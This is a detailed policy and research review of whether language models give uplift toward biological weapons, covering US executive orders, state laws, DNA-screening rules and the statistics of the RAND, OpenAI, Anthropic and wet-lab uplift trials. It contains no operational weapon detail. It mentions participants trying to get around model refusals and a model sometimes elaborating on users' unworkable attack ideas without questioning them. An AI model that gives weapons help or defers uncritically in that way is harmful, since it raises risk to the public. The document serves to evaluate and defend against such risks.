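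The July commitments and the October order both describe the danger as a lowering of barriers to acquiring and using weapons. Whoever drafted the order probably took this language from the commitments, which the White House had negotiated with the companies. If so, the companies' concerns reached the order more directly through the commitments than through the Senate hearing.

Screening is the measure that can least be credited to the warnings, because its supporters already had a proposal and were waiting for an occasion to advance it. Concern about AI got that proposal into a presidential order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's political momentum to bipartisan national-security concern, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

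### RAND and the policy fellows

The most direct evidence of outside influence on the order is a December 2023 Politico report that RAND had played a key role in drafting it and had promoted the reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Politico cited a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had long treated advanced AI and engineered pandemics as possible global catastrophes.

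A RAND spokesperson defended the organisation's part in the order, replying that it exists to do research and share its expertise with policymakers.

Politico had reported in October that Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the story feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, and that this would suit the leading AI companies. Horizon denied promoting a particular policy agenda through its fellows.

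This reporting is good evidence that RAND helped shape the order, but much weaker evidence that the money decided what RAND recommended. Matheny had told Congress in March that the government lacked people who could assess AI systems, and officials who lack expertise will naturally turn to an organisation that has it. Whether a model helps a beginner make a weapon also does not depend on who provided a grant.

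The funding affects how much weight officials should have given to agreement among their advisers. If one funder pays a think tank that advises the White House and also supports staff in Congress, officials may hear the same view from several sources that seem more independent than they are. Officials could have guarded against this by asking for evidence that did not depend on anyone's judgement, but very little existed in October 2023.

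### Revocation and the state laws

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. This ended the federal reporting duty. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a House subcommittee that December that companies could voluntarily report their safety tests to the government, but no federal law required them to. The review of new models that Trump set up in June 2026 was also voluntary, and it covered cyber risks but not biology.

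Parts of the order's approach survived in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure Biden had used as a stopgap. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Epoch AI's estimate puts Grok 4, which the federal rule never covered, above California's threshold.

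SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first way the law lists for this to happen is a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

SB 53's definition differs from Biden's in two useful ways. It specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it, so a model that gave expert help to a trained biologist would count. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which puts a version of the internet comparison into law. A company assessing its model under SB 53 therefore has a legal reason to ask what a person could have found without the model.

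The exclusion applies to public information, but much of what a chatbot might add comes from combining sources and answering a beginner's questions. Under this wording, a developer could argue that every fact in a dangerous answer was already public, and a regulator could reply that the answer as a whole was not available anywhere in similar form.

New York's RAISE Act started from a similar idea. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "critical harm" as one that a model causes or materially enables and that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in damage. It listed the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as one route to such harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, though neither state gave biological weapons a separate category.

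### A framework in limbo

Sources disagree about what happened to the 2024 screening framework after Biden left office. In June 2026, the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* reported that Trump had revoked it (mattsbiodefense, 2026). The health department's page described it as awaiting revision or replacement.

The health department was right, because Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, did not revoke the framework. In it, Trump gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework and told funding agencies to make sure that researchers bought from suppliers that followed the updated version. But there was no updated version for fifteen months after the deadline, so people understandably concluded that the old one no longer applied.

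Pannu complained in December 2025 that the delay had left the industry without regulatory clarity. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that a White House biosecurity team of about 30 people had been cut so far that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. A White House official replied that the administration was strengthening what the official called Biden's limited policy. Writing on 2 October in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) still expected suppliers to face a stricter screening standard from 13 October, without the guidance the government had promised them. At least some lawyers were therefore treating the existing rules as still in force.

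The May 2025 order also changed the reason for screening. Biden had presented screening as a defence against the misuse of AI. Trump's order is about gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible) and does not mention AI. Two administrations with opposite views of AI regulation supported the same measure for different reasons, which suggests that it would have had political support even without the warnings of 2023.

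AI companies made their argument again in June 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders and customers. Two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* describes a coalition ranging from the heads of the major laboratories to AI sceptics.

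The signatories wrote of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". Amodei signed the letter almost three years after telling senators that the biological risks were likely to arrive in two to three years, and it still described the erosion as something that might happen. People who want broad support for a letter tend to word it cautiously, so this wording does not show that his forecast was wrong, but it is not evidence that the forecast had come true either.

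The four executives were asking Congress to regulate an industry other than their own. The newsletter also pointed out that OpenAI announced a biodefence programme on the same day, and remarked that AI companies were selling the antidote to their own poison. The DNA suppliers that would be regulated did not object much. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, because those that screen orders currently compete with others that save money by not screening.

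### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

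Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now test them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, links the policy to growing worry that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. It also reports the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, one of the MIT researchers behind the 2023 warnings, welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States. She called screening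 one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

The policy still has the gap that CSET identified in 2023. It binds scientists with federal grants, whose institutions already oversee them, but not private laboratories, companies or individuals. The attacker feared in the 2023 warnings, an untrained person working alone or in a small group, would be very unlikely to hold a federal research grant. That person would be screened only if the supplier chose to screen all customers. Many suppliers do. A supplier that has paid for verified software to serve universities may find it simplest to use it on every order, but one with only private customers has little reason to buy it.

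Executive policies are also easy to undo, as Biden's order was. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one law early in the session that begins in January 2027. The law would cover every supplier selling to US customers, whether or not the buyer receives federal money. Markey proposed a similar rule in July 2023.

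## Attack-planning exercises with and without AI

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing participants who could use a language model with participants who could not, a comparison the 2023 tests had lacked. RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, and OpenAI asked individuals to work out the steps of one.

Organisers of these exercises typically recruit people who have no wish to attack anyone and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Everyone writes an attack plan, and experts score how well it would work. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates the model's uplift in planning. Nobody handles a pathogen, which keeps the exercise safe and fairly cheap, but it also means that a high score reflects only an expert's opinion of a written plan.

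### RAND's twelve teams

In a 2023 interim report, RAND researchers found that models could generate concerning text but left its practical effect to later research, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. Mouton and colleagues tried to measure that effect in a January 2024 study.

RAND formed twelve teams of three people to play the attackers. It wanted each team to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to language models, so these were not teams of novices. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, which RAND called A for one team and B for the other. RAND did not reveal which models these were.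 The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member, or up to 240 hours per plan.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (could not work at all) to 9 (had no flaws). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored the plans again.

RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a measure of viability by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. One team with model A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The lower figure is more appropriate because good logistics cannot make up for unworkable biology.

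| Viability score | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the four internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87) and teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25), but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the twelve plans was workable. The best scored 5.11, below RAND's "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

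Teams with a model averaged 0.75 points less than the others on the biology half of the score and 0.31 points more on the operations half. The largest gain was 0.88 points, for teams using model A on operations (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues think this could be random variation, which is reasonable given how many comparisons they made. A real gain would matter, though, because so few tests cover logistics.

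### Three extra teams

RAND also ran three teams with different backgrounds on the third scenario, each with access to a language model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores of all fifteen teams.

The members of the other extra team were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. They scored 5.24, the best result in the study. RAND had no internet-only team with similar members for comparison, so this score is not evidence that a model greatly helps people who know how to use it. The chat logs and interviews also indicated that the team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature and had not relied on the model for the central parts of its operational plan.

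Their score was probably too high as well. They started late, so only four experts judged their plan, and it never went through the two-day meeting. That process had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put this team at about 4.7, below the best of the regular teams.

The low scores of the two inexperienced teams are just as hard to interpret. Having a model did not make up for their lack of knowledge, but they might have done even worse without one.

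### What RAND's null result rules out

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models available in summer 2023 could not plan a biological attack, but their data support a narrower claim.

They report a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary if the study were repeated. Dividing −0.22 by −0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45. In an ordinary t-test with 10 degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.23 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. Recalculating from the twelve scores in the table, with a version of the test that lets one group vary more than the other, gives almost the same interval.

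The study is therefore good evidence against an average gain of more than about 0.8 points. A gain of that size would have raised the internet-only average from 3.5 to 4.3, and RAND describes a 4 as a plan with multiple flaws. So these models almost certainly did not turn teams like these into competent planners. But a gain of half a point, about a seventh of the internet-only average, is well within the interval, and so is a loss of a whole point.

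Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only changes of about one point. Even that is a little optimistic, because a true gain of exactly one point would have produced a statistically significant result only about half the time. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times larger, but the usual two-sided test would require one about 16 times larger, or nearly 200 teams.

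This imprecision comes mainly from the large differences between teams. Scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32 without a model and from 1.98 to 5.11 with one. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and scored lowest in its group. Leaving out that scenario widens the gap in favour of the internet-only teams from 0.22 to 0.57 points, so this one team shifted the result by more than the gap RAND reported. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a model.

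The models' safeguards also affected the result. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so most of its users went back to searching the web. Model B gave more information, but its users had to spend time checking it. RAND therefore measured the combined effect of a model and its safeguards, which is the right thing to measure if the concern is someone using a commercial chatbot as it comes. But Amodei had warned Congress about models without adequate guardrails, and RAND did not test any model whose safeguards had been removed.

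The team using model B in the first scenario told RAND that it had gotten the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of the twelve. This result fits Ouagrham-Gormley's point that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

Mouton and colleagues cautioned that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had nonetheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the findings of a study that had examined only plans.

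### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Rocco Casagrande, who had taken his test tubes to the White House the year before, co-wrote the study.

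The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so no participant learned how to complete a whole project. Gryphon's experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Half the participants finished within about three hours, a small fraction of the time RAND had allowed.

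On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. Participants with GPT-4 didn't work faster and found the tasks just as difficult. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

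The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had given the biologists a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the biologists'. The difference in gains could come from the people, the software or both, so it doesn't establish that trained people benefit most.

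The study is also weaker evidence about novices than the word "student" suggests. The students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. In two of the five tasks, access to GPT-4 raised them to the level of biologists working without it, though true beginners might not have reached that level.

Some of the improvement may have come from more detailed writing. OpenAI pointed out that language models produce long, detailed answers, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find. A grader using a checklist will reward the longer answer even if both participants know the same amount. Any exercise that scores written plans has this problem, which makes models look more useful than they are.

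OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already available online to the internet-only participants. It suggested that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. If that is right, slightly better access to information would not change the danger much.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI's null result depends on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of tests. Without it, 50 tests of a model that made no difference would produce an average of two or three "significant" results by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

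OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks, in each of two groups, which makes 50 tests. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, each test had to reach a significance threshold of 0.1% instead of 5%, making a real effect much harder to detect. With 25 people on each side, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations at the 5% threshold. At 0.1%, the difference would have had to be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

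OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if the company had looked only at total accuracy and so made no correction. It did not specify whether this applied to the biologists, the students or both. According to Walsh, critics objected that the correction had turned evidence of a possible danger into a finding of no significant effect.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to correct its results. Anyone who can choose among 50 comparisons after seeing them will usually find one that supports whatever they want to argue. But the Bonferroni correction is very strict when answers that score well on one measure tend to score well on another, as with accuracy and completeness. It also reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. In a study meant to give early warning of a catastrophe, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, as OpenAI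 itself pointed out.

The argument would hardly have arisen if OpenAI had chosen one main measure before the study began, and total accuracy was the obvious choice. Testing it once for biologists and once for students would have required a significance threshold of 2.5% rather than 0.1%. On balance, the critics were right that the correction was too severe for the question most readers cared about. Even under their analysis, the result is only suggestive, partly because OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and so make significance easier to reach.

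Statistical significance alone would not show whether the gain mattered. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of greater concern and found that more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. It admitted that it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. The scoring makes this harder to judge because, as Walsh notes, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones and could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

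Other developers got similar results in 2024. Meta ran a team-planning exercise with a web-only control group. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported no significant uplift, even though the teams' version of Llama 3 could search the web and run code. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a December review, found that every study with an internet comparison had reported a non-significant increase in risk. RAND had actually reported a decrease. The review also noted that Anthropic had claimed "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without fully reporting its methods.

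Several null results are stronger evidence than one. If three independent studies each had an even chance of missing a real effect, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But all of these studies used models from 2023 or the first half of 2024, and the RAND teams and OpenAI's students faced refusals from the models.

### Anthropic's novices

Few developers were publishing trials of this kind by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models.

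Anthropic described the trial in May 2025, in the system card for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic online resources, while the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. Two outside firms supplied the participants, whom Anthropic called novices, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans.

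The internet-only group scored 25% on average. Participants with Sonnet 4, the less capable model, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the internet-only score. The difference was much larger than RAND or OpenAI had found. Even so, every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic gave each average with a margin, which was ±13 percentage points for both the internet-only and Opus 4 groups. The Opus 4 result is very unlikely to be chance if those margins are standard deviations, but its statistical significance is borderline if they are standard errors.

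The ratio is less certain than the scores because the internet-only score is so low. Within the margins, Opus 4 could have multiplied the score by as little as 1.3 (from 38% to 50%) or by more than six (from 12% to 76%).

Anthropic had decided that a fivefold increase, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. But from the low baseline of 25%, even perfect plans could only quadruple a group's score, a gain of 75 percentage points. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' scores, neither threshold could have been met.

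Anthropic also had a lower threshold of 2.8 times, and considered the risk from any increase up to that level acceptable. The result for Opus 4 was below that threshold, but close enough that the company released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The comparison between the two models is this trial's most useful evidence on whether planning help grows with capability. Both groups did the same task and Deloitte graded both, so the gap between 42% and 63% probably reflects the models more than the trial's design. The gap supports the assumption behind Amodei's forecast that more capable models would fill in more of the missing steps. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released.

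### Trained biologists in 2026

Anthropic later recruited people with doctorates instead of novices for its trials. In April 2026 it reported two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. None of the participants had expertise in biological weapons or in defending against them.

In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. The scoring guide listed 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six participants used only the internet, ten used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview without its safeguards.

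Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. They were also significantly better than those of the internet-only group. With groups of six and twelve, a difference has to be a little more than one standard deviation to reach significance, so the effect was substantial. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable, and the Mythos Preview average was more than twice that. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two protocols had at least four.

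Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times, with a wider set of software tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those the biologists wrote with the model's help. Five runs are too few to show that the model did better alone, but they give no sign that a doctorate in biology added much. The trial's results on this task may therefore mostly reflect the model's ability rather than the user's.

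In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noted that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that used only the internet, so its conclusion about uplift, like those of the 2023 tests, depends on the graders' judgement of how much the model contributed.

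April 2026 falls within the period Amodei had named, yet a leading model without safeguards still could not give trained biologists every piece of a published procedure. That is evidence against his forecast as he worded it, though it comes from only one procedure. The situation was also changing quickly, and in June Anthropic described its judgement that Mythos 5 could not help create novel weapons as "much less clear" than for earlier models.

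### Why the results cannot be read as a trend

RAND found no detectable benefit from the models of 2023, and Anthropic found a large one in 2025 and 2026. The models improved in that time, but almost everything else about the exercises changed too, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

The most important difference between the studies is whether the models refused questions. RAND's teams and OpenAI's students used models that refused some of their questions, while Anthropic's participants used models that did not refuse, and OpenAI's biologists had access to a version of GPT-4 that did not either. The biologists' gain of 0.88 points was the largest of the 2024 results, which suggests that refusals hid some of the uplift in the groups whose models refused.

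The participants changed too, from mixed teams to students and biologists working alone, then to novices and finally to biologists again. The time allowed also changed, which matters because a group with only the internet can make up some of its disadvantage if it has weeks to read. Scores from different trials are not on a common scale either. Even within Anthropic's series, participants using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial, 6.6 against 5.6. But they had three days to complete the task instead of four, so the newer model was not necessarily worse.

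The internet-only group has also become more artificial. OpenAI disqualified anyone in that group who used an AI tool, including those built into search engines. Researchers running the physical laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023.

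The internet of 2023 is the right baseline for judging that year's warnings, which were about whether AI would add to the danger at all. It is less suitable for a company deciding whether to release its next model, because attackers can already use the previous ones. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 is more informative for that decision, and it shows a smaller change than a comparison with the 2023 internet would.

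### Companies testing their own models

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic ran these trials on their own products. Anthropic used outside graders for the 2025 plans and the 2026 attack scenarios, but it designed the trials, set the thresholds and decided what to publish. Outsiders cannot rescore the plans, because releasing them or the detailed scoring guides could help an attacker.

Walsh warned in 2024 that a perceived conflict of interest would remain as long as companies paid for their own studies. He also recognized that independent funding alone would not remove it, because a university or non-profit can test a model that lacks safeguards only if the developer provides it. A company that wants to release a product has a reason to hope for a low score, but it is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic's 2025 result led it to add restrictions.

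Setting a standard in advance gives a company less room to interpret results in its own favour. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises company assessments that relied on expert opinion, without control groups, random assignment or a statistical threshold fixed beforehand. Anthropic's more recent trials meet some of these criteria, since they have had numerical benchmarks and most have had a comparison group. However, the benchmarks specify only how large an effect must be, not the level of certainty required to conclude that it is real.

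Companies still depend heavily on exercises with people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* concluded that most of Anthropic's case that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons came from the model's failures in tests with expert and non-expert participants. With groups of about ten, a few unusually good or bad participants can change the result.

### From a plan to a weapon

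A plan's score could overstate or understate what its author would achieve. Graders following the scoring guides count an error as fatal if it would ruin the procedure, but a person in a laboratory would often notice the failure and try again. None of these exercises allows that, so they do not test whether a model would help someone find and correct a mistake, which may be where it is most useful.

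But even a perfect plan can fail if the person carrying it out lacks the skill, which was the difficulty at Stepnogorsk. Anthropic warns that even if a protocol in its virology trial received full marks, a large gap would remain between the protocol and its execution. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which partnered with OpenAI to study the problem in the lab, noted that the earlier experiments with GPT-4 had focused on written tasks.

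## Biology benchmarks and laboratory trials

In early 2025, language models began to outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. That summer, in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, those who could use models of the same generation completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those who could only search the web. The warnings of 2023 look prescient in light of the first result but exaggerated in light of the second, so it matters why the results differ.

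### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Jasper Götting of SecureBio and his colleagues published one called the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its questions are about troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has failed and what to do next.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used the test in a later experiment and described its format in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question presents a list of statements, four to ten in benchmarks of this type, and the test-taker must select every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and their colleagues.

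*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, compared with 43.8% for the leading model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that the model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of the experts.

The all-or-nothing scoring explains much of why experts fail almost four out of five questions in their own field. Suppose every question had five statements and people judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get 22% of the questions completely right, and someone who was right about 85% would get 44%. On those assumptions, o3 doubled the virologists' score by judging individual statements only moderately better than they did.

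A low score on a biology benchmark is more informative than a high one. As long as models did worse than experts, a company could argue that they were unlikely to coach anyone through difficult laboratory work. METR notes that companies once used benchmarks to help rule out risks but no longer can, because models now beat experts on most of them. The *International AI Safety Report* had already warned in January 2025 that rapid progress on these tests made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks" from models in the near future.

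Losing that reassurance is different from having evidence of danger. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice and describe a fault alone, without the technical description and the list of answers, including the right ones, that a test question provides.

### Novices with a model, and the model alone

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, tested whether novices could use the information the models provided. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. The models available included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

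Forty-seven of the participants had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computing task, either with or without models. The other ten had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they answered the questions in the remaining six benchmarks, alternating between using models and using only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) in the two conditions. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high with models, rising 12 percentage points from about 5% to a little over 17%.

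This is still a much larger effect than RAND or OpenAI found in 2024, and it appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that Zhang and colleagues report for experts. On a test about working with human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the conditions favored the novices. They could spend up to 90 minutes on each question, at least three times as long as the experts, who had no model. The experiment did not include a virologist with o3 and 90 minutes per question, who might have done better than either group.

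The sample is another weakness. Six of the eight benchmarks depend on the same ten people, although alternating the conditions makes differences in ability matter less by comparing each person with themselves. Some of the 57 participants had experience of testing language models, and a few found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online.

On most of the benchmarks, the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%, so novices could have almost doubled their score by copying a good model's answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when two models disagreed.

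On one of the long computing tasks, a virology design problem, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding and understanding the right source. The evidence for this is thin, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and on another computing task models raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%.

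### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the largest physical laboratory trial of its kind to that date. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

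Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to block dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

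There were 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks, using harmless materials, and could try each task as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues call three of the tasks the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were basic liquid handling and a measurement task. Together, the five tasks represent the kinds of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

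Staff gave each participant a goal but no instructions. Participants had to work out the method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues declared in advance that their main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The table's counts for individual tasks follow from the percentages, differences and ratios they report.

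| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 0.290 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5 (6.6%)** | **4 (5.2%)** | **0.759** |

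The p-values come from one-sided tests, and none is below 0.05.

For growing cells, the difference in success rates between people with and without models came close to statistical significance among all 153 who entered the trial, but did not reach it. Among the 128 who met the attendance requirement, the difference was significant, with 79.7% of those with models succeeding and 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). The result for all 153 is safer to rely on, because dropping people after random assignment can undo the balance between the groups. People with models succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), so models probably gave some help.

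### Nine completions

The main comparison rests on the nine people who finished, four with models and five without. Two more finishers would have put the group with models ahead, but at least 13 of its 77 members would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, sizing the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, but still overestimated both what novices could do and how much the models would help them.

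With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with models cutting completions by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

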